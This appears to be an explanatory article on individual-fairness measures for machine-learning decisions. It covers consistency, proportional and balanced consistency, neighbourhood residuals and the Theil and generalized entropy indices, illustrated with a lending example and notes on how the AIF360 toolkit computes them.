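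Two hypothetical groups of ten job applicants have suitability scores from 0 to 1. In each group, two people score above 0.5. The other eight all score exactly 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. Someone then lowers every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4, subtracts 0.1 from all higher scores and leaves lower ones unchanged. No two applicants' scores are further apart than before, so a model that satisfied the condition still does. But the first group's average has fallen by 0.1 and the second group's by only 0.02.

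Folding goes further and reverses the order of applicants within a range. If the range is 0.5 to 0.6, an applicant with 0.6 drops to 0.4, one with 0.5 keeps that score, and everyone above 0.6 loses 0.2. An applicant with 0.45 now ranks above the one who had 0.6. Räz proves that folding a range can create a gap between the groups' averages twice as large as the gap from contracting it.

*iFair* measures consistency by comparing a person with each neighbour separately. Neither change can lower this score, because neither increases the difference between any two people. The score rises if any difference between neighbours shrinks, so an auditor who relied on it alone could record an improvement while one group became worse off.

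The trick works only if the groups' scores have different distributions, so that one group is concentrated in the range that the manipulator targets. Comparing the groups' average scores before and after the change reveals the manipulation. Räz also recommends requiring, where appropriate, that a model preserve the order of people as well as their distances. This would rule out folding but not all contractions. Contractions are more likely than folding to happen by accident, for example when a developer sorts scores into risk bins.

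### What the average conceals

The same average can also describe very different patterns of treatment. With a thousand people and k set to 10, a consistency score of 0.9 may mean that everybody has the same decision as nine of their ten neighbours, or that 900 people have the same decision as all their neighbours and 100 have the same decision as none of theirs. In the second case, the model could be treating those 100 people quite arbitrarily.

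According to *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu worry in *Beyond Consistency* (2025) that averaging consistency scores may obscure individual fairness and that the result is sensitive to the underlying metric. Zhao and Ng define two summaries that Waller and colleagues propose. Both start from each person's consistency, which for yes/no decisions is the share of that person's k neighbours with the same decision, and both set a threshold, here 0.5.

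- The Proportional Consistency Score (PCS) is the share of people whose own consistency reaches the threshold.
- The Balanced Conditioned Consistency (BCC) adds up the consistency of the people who reach the threshold, counts everyone else as zero, and divides by the total number of people.

In the example of a thousand people, the PCS differs between the models (1.0 for the first and 0.9 for the second), but the BCC is 0.9 for both. The BCC is useful in other cases, such as when everyone agrees with only six of their ten neighbours. The PCS would still be 1.0, but the BCC would be 0.6.

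For the twenty applicants, with savings as the only feature and k = 5, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Consistency | PCS | BCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-copying | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Single-threshold | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Postcode | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Accept-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reject-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary consistency lowers the single-threshold rule's score just for drawing a line. Fleisher cites a similar complaint from the legal scholars Johnson and Jordan, who observed that strictly requiring like cases to be treated alike would forbid minimum ages for driving. The PCS corrects this defect and gives the rule 1.00, because even the applicants next to the line get the same outcome as three of their five neighbours. Under label-copying, six people get a different outcome from most of their neighbours.

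The other weaknesses remain. Those six people are three members of A who got loans and three members of B who did not. Constant rules still score 1.00. If the analyst weights postcode heavily and sets k to 2, the label-copying and single-threshold rules both have a PCS of 1.00 and a BCC of 0.90.

Zhao and Ng computed the new summaries for neural networks trained without a fairness penalty. On the Adult income data with k = 5, the mean consistency was 0.893 and the PCS was 0.914, so about one person in twelve received a different decision from most of their neighbours. On the COMPAS data on reoffending, the mean was 0.880 and the PCS was 0.904, or about one person in ten. The choice of k mattered here too, as the mean on COMPAS fell to 0.830 with k = 15.

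The PCS on Adult rose from 0.914 to 0.921 when k went from 5 to 10, even though the mean fell. The threshold probably explains this, because an even split counts as a pass and is possible with ten neighbours but not with five.

Another response to averaging is to examine individual cases. Individual Consistency eXplorer is a dashboard available on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Users define how to measure similarity, compute five metrics that summarise consistency, and then inspect particular individuals alongside the people most similar to them.

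### A score for each person

Zhao and Ng make the individual's gap their main result instead of a step towards an average. They call it a residual. If fᵢ is the prediction for person i, the residual is

$$r_i = f_i - \sum_j P_{ij} f_j,$$

where the weights Pᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each person. Its absolute size is that person's fairness score, and 0 is best. There is no fixed number of neighbours. Everyone within a distance τ counts, and closer people have more weight.

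In the main experiments this weighting hardly matters. The weight before rescaling is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance and γ is 0.001. Someone at the maximum distance of 5 therefore gets about 97.5% of the weight of someone at distance 0. The neighbourhoods are also far larger than in AIF360. On Adult, a radius of 5 includes 5% to 10% of all pairs, so the model's prediction for a typical person in the test data is compared with an average over several hundred others.

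The proof that small gaps between pairs keep the residual small is short. Suppose that, for any two people within τ of each other, the predictions differ by at most a constant c times their distance. Because the weights add up to 1, the residual equals the weighted average of the differences fᵢ − fⱼ. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values, which gives

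$$|r_i| \le \sum_j P_{ij}\,|f_i-f_j| \le c\,\tau.$$

The converse fails because opposite differences can cancel, as they can in the mean version of consistency. Zhao and Ng defend this as intentional, since the score is meant to find people whose predictions differ from those of the people around them, without requiring every pair to agree. They recommend that auditors who care about particular pairs measure the pairwise differences directly, and they report those differences as well.

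A person with nobody else within the radius τ gets a perfect residual of zero, because each person counts among their own neighbours, as in AIF360. Zhao and Ng warn that such a zero is not evidence of fairness. Isolated people made up 1.5% of the test cases on Adult and 0.3% on COMPAS, but 25% to 27% on WHAS, a small dataset on mortality. These unusual people go untested, and they may be the ones whose predictions rest on the least evidence.

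A larger radius gives isolated people neighbours, but only by comparing everyone with less similar people. On the Adult dataset, widening the radius from the 5th to the 25th percentile of distances cut the share of isolated people in the training data from 2.9% to 0.4%. With a fixed k, everyone has neighbours, but an unusual person's neighbours may not be similar at all, and the score doesn't show this. Zhao and Ng publish the share of people with at least one real neighbour alongside their fairness results, so readers can see the gap in coverage.

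The score also depends on who else is in the data. The label-copying rule refuses the member of B at savings level 5 and the four nearest members of B, so an auditor who examined only the branch in B's postcode would find nothing wrong. Once the auditor adds the members of A, three of the level-5 applicant's five nearest neighbours have loans, although neither the applicant nor the decision has changed. Zhao and Ng accept that their score describes a person relative to a comparison population. They suggest keeping a fixed reference population for judging new cases one at a time.

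### Training for local agreement

Zhao and Ng also penalize the average squared residual during training. The next table compares results without the penalty and with the strongest penalty they tried, for one of two closely related versions of the method. Consistency, PCS and BCC use k = 5.

| Data and penalty | AUC | Mean residual | Consistency | PCS | BCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 0.877 | 0.0748 | 0.893 | 0.914 | 0.871 |
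| Adult, strongest | 0.874 | 0.0139 | 0.947 | 0.956 | 0.938 |
| COMPAS, none | 0.674 | 0.1002 | 0.880 | 0.904 | 0.852 |
| COMPAS, strongest | 0.618 | 0.0002 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.989 |

Agreement with neighbours improved on Adult with almost no loss of predictive performance, but on COMPAS the model lost about a third of its margin over chance when agreement became near-perfect. This resembles the earlier LFR result but is much less extreme.

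The average difference between pairs of neighbours fell by 25% on Adult and 68% on COMPAS, so cancellation can't explain all of the improvement. But the mean residual fell by more, about 81% on Adult and over 99% on COMPAS, which suggests that cancellation explains some of it.

The residual penalty's advantage over other methods varies. Zhao and Ng compared models on the Adult dataset by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, and by the share of people whose residual exceeded 0.005. SenSeI, an earlier method for individual fairness, reached 71.0% balanced accuracy, with 19.4% of people above that limit. The residual penalty reached 73.7%, with 18.1% above it. A standard penalty on the differences between pairs did almost as well, with 73.5% and 18.0%.

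The two penalties differed more in salary prediction. The pairwise penalty raised the root-mean-square error from about 5,250 to 10,750, while the residual penalty raised it only to about 5,590. But the pairwise penalty brought neighbours' predictions much closer together, so neither model was better on both measures.

An average residual can hide badly treated people, just as average consistency can, so Zhao and Ng also tried penalties that focus on the largest residuals. In the salary task, penalizing the average size of the residuals left 7.6% of people with residuals above a limit of 0.05. Penalizing the worst case reduced that to 1.3%, but the mean absolute error rose from about 8,240 to 10,940.

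The results are least reassuring for finding the individuals whom a model treats inconsistently. Zhao and Ng ranked people by their residuals and by how often their decisions differed from those of their five nearest neighbours. For the models without a penalty, the rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means identical and 0 means no relation, was 0.26 on Adult and −0.04 on COMPAS. One person on Adult received the same decision as all five neighbours but had a larger residual than 99.7% of the test cases. Another received a different decision from all five neighbours but had one of the smallest residuals.

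Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between decisions and probabilities. At the usual threshold of 0.5, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions, while 0.6 and 0.99 lead to the same one. The second person's case is more likely due to the scores' different comparison groups, which contain five people for one score and often hundreds for the other. Zhao and Ng suggest that such cases can arise near the decision threshold, but the model gave this person a probability of 0.04, far from 0.5. An auditor choosing cases for review would get largely different lists of people from the two scores.

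## The Theil index: how unequally a model's decisions benefit people

Unlike consistency, the Theil index depends on the true labels. An analyst first turns each decision into a benefit, which is high if the person got a better outcome than their label warrants and low if they got a worse one. The index then measures how unequal the benefits are, using a formula that economists devised for incomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same benefit and rises as the benefits become more unequal.

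### Theil's measure of income inequality

The Dutch economist Henri Theil introduced the index in his 1967 book *Economics and Information Theory*. Conceição and Ferreira (2000), in *The Young Person’s Guide to the Theil Index*, explain it as a comparison between each group's share of the population and its share of the income. They ranked 108 countries by income per person in 1970. The richer 54 countries had 36% of the people and 82% of the income, and the poorer 54 had 64% of the people and 18% of the income. To calculate the index, we divide each group's income share by its population share, take the natural logarithm, multiply by the income share and add the results:

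$$0.82\,\ln\frac{0.82}{0.36} + 0.18\,\ln\frac{0.18}{0.64} \approx 0.45.$$

If each group's share of the income had matched its share of the people, both fractions would be 1, so both logarithms and the index would be 0. A group whose share of the income is smaller than its share of the people contributes a negative term, but the positive terms always outweigh the negative ones.

The same calculation works for individuals, because each person can count as a group of one. Each of n people has a population share of 1/n, and dividing a person's income share by 1/n gives their income divided by the mean income. The index for individuals is therefore an average that depends only on the ratio of each income to the mean.

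Theil derived the formula from information theory, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty. Conceição and Ferreira quote the economist Amartya Sen, who called the formula arbitrary and not "exactly overflowing with intuitive sense". *Shannon-Theil-Rawls* (Kanbur, 2024) offers a more intuitive reading. Suppose we draw one dollar at random from everyone's income and use yes/no questions to find out whose it was. If twenty people have equal incomes, the dollar could belong to any of them. If ten of them have all the money in equal shares, we need one question fewer on average. The Theil index measures how many fewer questions we need than if incomes were equal, with each question counting as ln 2, or 0.693.

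### The benefit of a decision

To apply the index to a model's decisions, Speicher and colleagues needed something to take the place of income. They defined the benefit to person i as

$$b_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i + 1,$$

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and yᵢ is the true label. Label 1 has to stand for the desirable outcome, such as getting a loan.

| Decision | Prediction | True label | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
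| Uncreditworthy applicant gets a loan (false positive) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Creditworthy applicant gets a loan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncreditworthy applicant is refused | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Creditworthy applicant is refused (false negative) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The benefit measures what people got relative to what they deserved, so an uncreditworthy applicant who is refused a loan has the same benefit as a creditworthy applicant who gets one. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, explain the two kinds of mistake by who would object. A creditworthy applicant would consider a refusal unfair, while other people would consider it unfair if an uncreditworthy applicant got a loan, because that applicant would have received more than they deserved.

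The difference between prediction and label is −1 for a false negative, 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a false positive. Adding 1 removes the negative number, which many inequality measures can't handle. The formula divides by the mean benefit, so the index is undefined when everyone's benefit is 0, which happens when a model wrongly refuses everyone.

The definition treats the label as what the person deserves, so the meaning of a benefit depends on where the labels come from. The single-threshold rule gives a loan to the member of group B at savings level 6, whose label is 0, so this person's benefit is 2. If prejudiced loan officers set the labels, a benefit of 2 means only that the rule treated the applicant better than the officers would have.

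Speicher and colleagues treat the values 0, 1 and 2 as one possible choice. They argue that a notion of fairness determines which outcomes are better than others, while the exact numbers depend on context and can be hard to set. An analyst who cared only about who gets loans could assign a benefit of 1 to every acceptance and 0 to every refusal. *Fairboard* (2026) uses the Theil index and six other inequality measures to study how evenly the performance of healthcare models is distributed across patients. Its Theil values describe inequality in performance, so they aren't comparable with values based on the benefits in the table.

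### The generalized entropy formula

The Theil index belongs to a family called the generalized entropy indices. For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ and mean benefit μ, let xᵢ be the ratio bᵢ/μ, which expresses person i's benefit as a multiple of the mean. The index with parameter α is

$$GE_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{x_1^{\alpha}+\dots+x_n^{\alpha}}{n}-1\right).$$

This formula doesn't work when α is 0 or 1, because it then divides by zero. Its value does approach a limit as α approaches 1. The ratios average exactly 1, so replacing the 1 in the large brackets with their average changes nothing. The index is then 1/α times the average, over all n people, of

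$$\frac{x_i^{\alpha}-x_i}{\alpha-1},$$

which approaches xᵢ ln xᵢ as α approaches 1. The limit is the Theil index:

$$T = \frac{x_1\ln x_1+\dots+x_n\ln x_n}{n}.$$

The logarithm of 0 is undefined, but 0 ln 0 counts as 0 by convention, so a person with no benefit adds nothing to the sum. This convention matches the limit, because when xᵢ is 0, the fraction above is 0 for every positive α other than 1. People with no benefit still affect the index by lowering the mean, which raises everybody else's ratio.

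Setting α to 2 gives half the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Speicher and colleagues used this version in their experiments, and *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* follows them. Setting α to 0 gives the average of ln(μ/bᵢ), which is infinite if anyone has a benefit of 0. A false negative has a benefit of 0 under the definition above, so a single one makes this version useless.

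The ten people whom Speicher and colleagues use to compare two unfair models provide a simple check of the formula. The first model makes two mistakes of each kind, so two people have a benefit of 0, two have a benefit of 2 and six have a benefit of 1. The mean is 1, and

$$GE_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\cdot 0^2+6\cdot 1^2+2\cdot 2^2}{10}-1\right) = \frac{1}{2}(1.4-1) = 0.2.$$

The second model makes three mistakes of each kind, and the same calculation gives 0.3. Speicher and colleagues report these values. The Theil index ranks the two models in the same order, with 0.277 for the first and 0.416 for the second.

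An illustration in the paper lists the first model's benefits as 2 for false negatives and 0 for false positives, the reverse of the definition. The total is unaffected because the model makes the same number of mistakes of each kind, but the averages for two of the three groups are swapped. Anyone checking the example against the paper should therefore calculate the benefits from the labels and predictions.

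### Why this family of measures

Speicher and colleagues justify their choice by listing axioms that a measure of inequality should satisfy. An example with three loan applicants illustrates most of them. A lender wrongly refuses the first, decides correctly about the second and wrongly accepts the third, so their benefits are 0, 1 and 2. The mean is 1 and the Theil index is (2 ln 2)/3, or 0.462.

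Anonymity requires the measure to depend only on the benefits, not on who receives them. If the first and third applicants trade places, the benefits become 2, 1 and 0, and the index is still 0.462. Speicher and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz condition lacks this property because it depends on each person's features. Anonymity also means the index can't show whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group.

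Population invariance means that copying the whole population leaves the measure unchanged. Two applicants with benefits 0 and 2 have a Theil index of 0.693, as do four applicants with benefits 0, 0, 2 and 2. A bank can therefore compare the index for a branch with 200 applicants with the index for a branch with 20,000.

Under the transfer principle, which goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, moving some benefit from a person with more to a person with less must reduce inequality, provided that it doesn't reverse their positions. If we take half a unit from the third applicant and give it to the first, the benefits become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the index falls from 0.462 to 0.087. Yes/no decisions don't allow half units, so the only transfer that reduces inequality is to correct one false positive and one false negative together, which gives all three applicants a benefit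 of 1. The principle doesn't determine how the index should change when a lender corrects only one of the mistakes, because this changes the total benefit.

Under zero-normalisation, the measure is 0 when everyone has the same benefit. It is therefore 0 for three correct decisions, and also for three false positives, which each give a benefit of 2.

Scale invariance means that multiplying every benefit by the same positive number doesn't change the Theil index. For incomes, measured inequality is therefore the same in dollars as in cents. For decisions, suppose one lender refuses a creditworthy applicant and decides correctly about a second applicant, which gives benefits of 0 and 1. Another lender also refuses a creditworthy applicant, but lends to a second person who will default, which gives benefits of 0 and 2. The second pair is twice the first, so the Theil index is 0.693 for both lenders,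 although one made one mistake and the other made two.

Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, notes that scale invariance is open to question even for incomes, since a change that reduces inequality in a poor society might not count as a reduction if everyone were prosperous. An alternative is to require that adding the same amount to every income leave inequality unchanged. The generalized entropy indices don't meet this requirement, so the 1 in the definition of benefit affects the result even though its only purpose is to avoid negative numbers.

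The generalized entropy indices aren't the only measures that satisfy these five axioms. Speicher and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Anthony Shorrocks and summarise it as showing that no other differentiable family satisfies population invariance and scale invariance, but their summary leaves out a condition. The sum of the indices for α = 1 and α = 2 is differentiable and satisfies all five axioms, but it isn't in the family. The Gini coefficient, one of the measures economists use most, also satisfies them, although it isn't differentiable everywhere.

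The missing condition is additive decomposability. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, defined this as total inequality being equal to a weighted sum of the inequality within subgroups plus a contribution from the differences between their means. Bourguignon (1979) used a similar definition in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*. Shorrocks showed that the decomposable measures that don't depend on the mean form a one-parameter family, which includes two formulas proposed by Theil and the squared coefficient of variation. The case for these indices over the Gini coefficient therefore depends largely on wanting to separate inequality between groups from inequality within them.

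### A formula that needs only two numbers

With yes/no decisions, benefits take only three values, so the Theil index has a much simpler form. Let f be the share of all people who are false positives and m the share who are false negatives. Everyone else, a share of 1 − f − m, has a benefit of 1. The mean benefit is

$$\mu = 2f + (1-f-m) = 1+f-m.$$

The false negatives contribute nothing to the sum, so the index is

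$$T = f\,\frac{2}{\mu}\ln\frac{2}{\mu} + (1-f-m)\,\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\mu}.$$

Writing ln(2/μ) as ln 2 − ln μ, and ln(1/μ) as −ln μ, we can collect the terms that contain ln μ:

$$T = \frac{2f\ln 2}{\mu} - \frac{2f+(1-f-m)}{\mu}\,\ln\mu.$$

The numerator of the second fraction is μ itself, so the fraction equals 1, which leaves

$$T = \frac{2f\ln 2}{\mu} - \ln\mu.$$

The same method gives the index for α = 2:

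$$GE_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1+3f-m}{\mu^2}-1\right).$$

Calculating either index therefore requires only the numbers of false positives, false negatives and people, not individual records. The shares f and m differ from the false positive and false negative rates that usually appear in reports on models. The false positive rate, for example, divides the number of false positives by the number of people with label 0, whereas f divides it by the total number of people. On the twenty applicants, accept-all has a false positive rate of 100%, but f is 0.5.

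When the two kinds of mistake are equally common, μ is 1 and the Theil index is 2f ln 2, so doubling the number of mistakes doubles the index. When there are no false positives, the index is −ln(1 − m), which grows without limit as m approaches 1. Unlike consistency, the Theil index has a worst value that depends on the size of the population. If one person has all the benefit, the index equals ln n, which is about 3.0 for twenty people and 6.9 for a thousand.

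### The five rules

Dividing each rule's false positives and false negatives by the twenty applicants gives f and m, and the formulas give the rest.

| Rule | f | m | Mean benefit | Theil index | Index with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-copying | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-threshold | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.139 | 0.100 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept-all | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
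| Reject-all | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

Consistency gave accept-all and reject-all the same perfect score, but the Theil index gives them very different scores. Under reject-all, ten people share all the benefit and ten have none. In Kanbur's thought experiment, this situation saves exactly one question, which is why the index is ln 2. Under accept-all, the ten people with bad labels each have a benefit of 2 and the other ten each have 1, so the benefit is spread more evenly and the index is lower.

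The rule with the fewest mistakes doesn't always have the lowest index. Accept-all makes ten mistakes and single-threshold makes four, yet accept-all has the lower index. The order depends partly on the numbers chosen for the benefit. Jin and colleagues allow a correct decision to be worth c, a false positive c + a and a false negative c − a, where a is positive and c − a is at least 1. If we raise the benefits to 9, 10 and 11, keeping them 1 apart, the Theil index is 0.0010 for single-threshold and 0.0011 for accept-all, so the order reverses even though the decisions and the ranking of outcomes are the same.

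The choice of α can also change which of two rules scores as more unequal. Two more rules for the twenty applicants show this. The first wrongly refuses four people and makes no other mistakes. The second wrongly refuses three and wrongly accepts three.

| Mistakes | Theil index | Index with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four false negatives | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Three false negatives, three false positives | 0.208 | 0.150 |

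The Theil index is lower for the rule with six mistakes, while the index with α = 2 is lower for the rule with four. A larger α makes the index more sensitive to inequality among people with high benefits, so the three false positives count more heavily. The axioms don't determine which α is right for lending or any other decision, so an analyst has to justify the choice, or at least report whether other values would change how the rules rank.

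Differences between scores also need careful interpretation. Cowell explains that economists usually treat an inequality index as ordinal, meaning that it ranks distributions but the size of the gaps between them has no meaning. Squaring every value of the index would keep the ranking but change the ratios. Reject-all is about twelve times as unequal as accept-all by the Theil index but only nine times as unequal with α = 2, and neither ratio measures how much more unfair it is.

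### How software computes the index

IBM's AIF360 toolkit, which also computes consistency, includes the Theil index among its measures for classification. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which introduced the toolkit, counts more than 71 bias metrics in the first release. The user supplies one dataset with the true labels and another with the model's predictions. The AIF360 source code converts each label and prediction to 1 if it is favourable and 0 otherwise, then calculates the benefit as one plus the prediction minus the label.

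Its general function for generalized entropy uses α = 2 by default, and a separate function for the Theil index calls the general one with α = 1. Running the general function with its default settings therefore gives 0.100 for the single-threshold rule instead of the Theil index of 0.139. Papers that report a "generalized entropy index" need to state α because the result depends on it.

Computers can't take the logarithm of 0, so the code rewrites the Theil formula slightly. It calculates each person's term as

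$$\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^{b_i}\right],$$

which equals (bᵢ/μ) ln(bᵢ/μ) whenever the benefit is positive. For a person with no benefit, the expression in square brackets is 0 to the power of 0. The software evaluates this as 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the term disappears as the convention requires.

The most important setting is the favourable label. The benefit formula requires 1 to be the outcome that is good for the person, so for the COMPAS data on reoffending, Speicher and colleagues made "will not reoffend" the positive class. An analyst might instead use 1 for a defendant who reoffends, because that is the event to predict. Using the wrong label swaps the false positives and false negatives. Among the twenty applicants, it would raise the Theil index of accept-all from 0.057 to 0.693. A second version of AIF360's function, designed to match scikit-learn,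 treats 1 as the positive label by default, so users of data like COMPAS may need to change that setting.

The source code also ignores any weights the dataset gives to people when it computes the Theil index, although it uses them when it counts predicted positives and negatives. An analyst with a weighted survey sample could therefore report an acceptance rate for the whole population beside a Theil index that describes only the sample.

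An earlier version of the code contains two errors that affect related measures, but not the Theil index itself. For α = 0, the code divides by the mean benefit once more than its own documented formula does, so accept-all gets 0.039 instead of 0.059. The code also calculates the coefficient of variation as twice the square root of the index for α = 2, when it should be the square root of twice the index, as AIF360's current documentation states. This makes the coefficient about 41% too high, so single-threshold would get 0.632 instead of 0.447.

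Other libraries follow the same definitions. In *Generalized entropy (GE)*, the documentation for Amazon's SageMaker, a service for building models, defines the benefit the same way, with 2 for a false positive and 0 for a false negative. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which documents another fairness library, gives the same formulas and also defines the Theil index as the case α = 1. Analysts who want different benefits can use an AIF360 function that accepts any list of values. They could enter 9, 10 and 11, or a measure of how much each person actually gains from a loan.

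## What the Theil index rewards and what it ignores

For yes/no decisions, the Theil index depends only on f and m, the shares of people who are false positives and false negatives. Two models that make the same number of each mistake therefore get the same score no matter who is affected, and most objections to the index stem from this.

### Similar people or equally deserving people

The single-threshold rule makes two mistakes of each kind among the twenty applicants, so its Theil index is 0.139. A hypothetical spiteful rule follows the labels with four exceptions. It refuses the two wealthiest members of group B, at savings levels 9 and 10, and lends to the two poorest members of group A, at levels 1 and 2. It also makes two mistakes of each kind, so it has the same index. But with savings as the only feature and k = 1, the single-threshold rule has a consistency of 1.00 and the spiteful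 rule has a consistency of 0.20, because the spiteful rule gives the two applicants with the same savings different decisions at eight of the ten levels.

Speicher and colleagues answer this objection by defining individual fairness as giving similar outcomes to people who deserve similar outcomes, which means comparing people with the same label. By that standard the two rules are equally unfair, since each rejects two deserving applicants and accepts two undeserving ones. This standard also detects reversed decisions, which consistency does not. Reversing every decision of the single-threshold rule raises its Theil index from 0.139 to 0.555.

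The answer is weaker when the label depends partly on luck. Suppose two applicants have identical records, and after the decision one of them loses a job and can't repay. If the lender refuses both, the index for the pair is 0.693, and if it accepts both, the index is 0.057. The index is 0 only if the lender happens to accept the one who will repay and refuse the other, which means treating two identical applicants differently. So a decision can be fair when people are compared by their labels but unfair when they are compared by their records.

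### When the labels are wrong

The label-copying rule has an index of 0, the best possible, which is reasonable if the labels record actual repayment. Suppose instead that they record the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, and that the applicants who would have repaid are those at level 6 or higher in both groups. Measured against who would have repaid, label-copying wrongly accepts two members of A and wrongly refuses two members of B, so its index rises to 0.139. The single-threshold rule's index falls from 0.139 to 0, although neither rule's decisions have changed.

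*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) uses the Theil index as its measure of individual fairness and treats a value close to 0 as a proxy for fair learning. How reliably a low value indicates fairness depends on the quality of the repayment records used to calculate it.

COMPAS, the reoffending dataset that Speicher and colleagues used in their experiments, has the same problem. Its "ground truth" is whether police rearrested the defendant within two years (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that rearrest data magnify racial disparities instead of reflecting actual risk, and that reliable figures on who commits crimes don't exist. They conclude that error rates are a bad guide to the cost of fairness when errors are measured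 in a biased way. The same must hold for the Theil index, because it is calculated from error counts.

Biased labels can also make a better model look worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) considers two people who live in differently policed neighbourhoods. Knowing the neighbourhood helps a model predict arrests, because the person in the heavily policed area is more likely to be rearrested. But it also leads the model to rate that person as more likely to commit crime, which may be false. In simulations, a complex model predicted arrests better than a simple one, but under some conditions the simple model predicted actual offending better.

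*ABCFair* (2024) found a similar reversal in a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

The distortion can hide a growing gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) corrupted the labels in a set of face images and measured how well a model outlined regions for two subgroups. As the corruption setting rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between the subgroups appeared to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0%, but measured against clean labels it grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls this the "biased ruler" effect. Neither experiment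 used the Theil index, but any measure that takes the labels as correct can be wrong in the same way.

The Theil index is best suited to cases where people broadly agree on what the right decision would have been, but analysts rarely have reliable labels. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) recommends comparing selection rates between groups when historical data are probably prejudiced and there is no agreed ground truth, and gives hiring, loans and education as examples.

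### The extra weight on wrongful refusals

If 10% of people are false negatives and the model makes no other mistakes, the Theil index is 0.105. If 10% are false positives instead, it is 0.031. The values differ because the index depends on the ratio of each person's benefit to the mean. A false positive has a benefit of 2, which is twice the benefit of a person whose case the model decided correctly, while a false negative has a benefit of 0.

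False positives alone can raise the index to at most 0.060. The index reaches that value when they make up about 39% of the population, then falls as more people share a benefit of 2 and benefits become more equal again. False negatives alone raise the index above 0.060 once they reach 6% of the population. A rule that accepts everyone produces no false negatives, so it is hard to beat on this index, which explains why accept-all scored better than single-threshold despite making more mistakes.

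Whether wrongful refusals deserve this extra weight depends on the decision. In pretrial release, where label 1 means the defendant won't reoffend, a false negative is someone the court jails needlessly. There is some evidence that people consider this a grave harm. Inquest, a criminal justice publication, describes surveys in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The typical respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary or robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault.

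Needless detention may also be common. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a label of "high risk for violence" is correct only 8% to 17% of the time. If a court detained everyone with that label, most of the people it detained would be false negatives under the index. The same paper cites Stevenson and Mayson's conclusion that detention is justified only when the risk is substantially higher than 50%.

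All this supports weighting false negatives heavily, but not assigning a benefit of 2 to a false positive. The defendant gains from release, but the harm falls on a victim who is usually not in the dataset, so an index of how benefits are spread among defendants doesn't count it.

For loans, even the borrower may lose from a false positive. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that a default impoverishes the borrower as well as reducing the lender's profit, and that models usually ignore this. According to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), a refusal may lower someone's credit score, but much less than a default would. A benefit of 2 for an unaffordable loan makes sense as a measure of getting more than one deserves, but it could be badly wrong as a measure of how well the borrower ends up.

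### Perfect fairness, perfect accuracy and everything in between

Speicher and colleagues proved that a perfectly fair model is available exactly when a perfectly accurate one is. (The printed proposition repeats the fairness condition where the accuracy condition belongs, but the proof makes the meaning clear.) One direction is easy to prove, because if a model makes no mistakes, everyone's benefit is 1, and equal benefits give an index of 0.

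For the other direction, suppose everyone has the same benefit. If it is 1, the model is already perfect. If it is 2, the model has accepted everyone and every label is 0, so reversing all its decisions makes it perfect. If it is 0, the model has rejected everyone and every label is 1, so the same reversal works. The proof assumes that the exact reverse of every available model is also available.

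Perfect models are rare, and among imperfect ones the fairest and the most accurate can be far apart. The proof uses a population of people with identical records, fewer than half of whom have good labels. Say there are a hundred applicants and twenty would repay. The most accurate decision is to refuse them all, which gives twenty people a benefit of 0 and eighty a benefit of 1. Two steps lead to a more equal distribution:

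- Double every benefit, so that twenty people have 0 and eighty have 2. By scale invariance, the index stays the same.
- Take one unit from sixteen of the people with 2 and give it to sixteen of those with 0. By the transfer principle, the index falls.

Four people now have 0, thirty-two have 1 and sixty-four have 2. A lottery that gives each applicant an 80% chance of a loan produces this distribution on average, so by the index it is fairer than refusing everyone. The argument works for any share of good labels between zero and one half, and for any inequality measure that has these properties and doesn't depend on population size.

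Speicher and colleagues then looked for the fairest decision as measured by the generalized entropy index with α = 2. As the chance of acceptance increases from 0 to 1, the index rises and then falls, so its lowest value must come from accepting either no one or everyone. Accepting everyone gives the lower value.

| Decision | Accuracy | Theil index | Index with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 80% | 0.223 | 0.125 |
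| Accept each with an 80% chance | 32% | 0.085 | 0.063 |
| Accept everyone | 20% | 0.028 | 0.025 |

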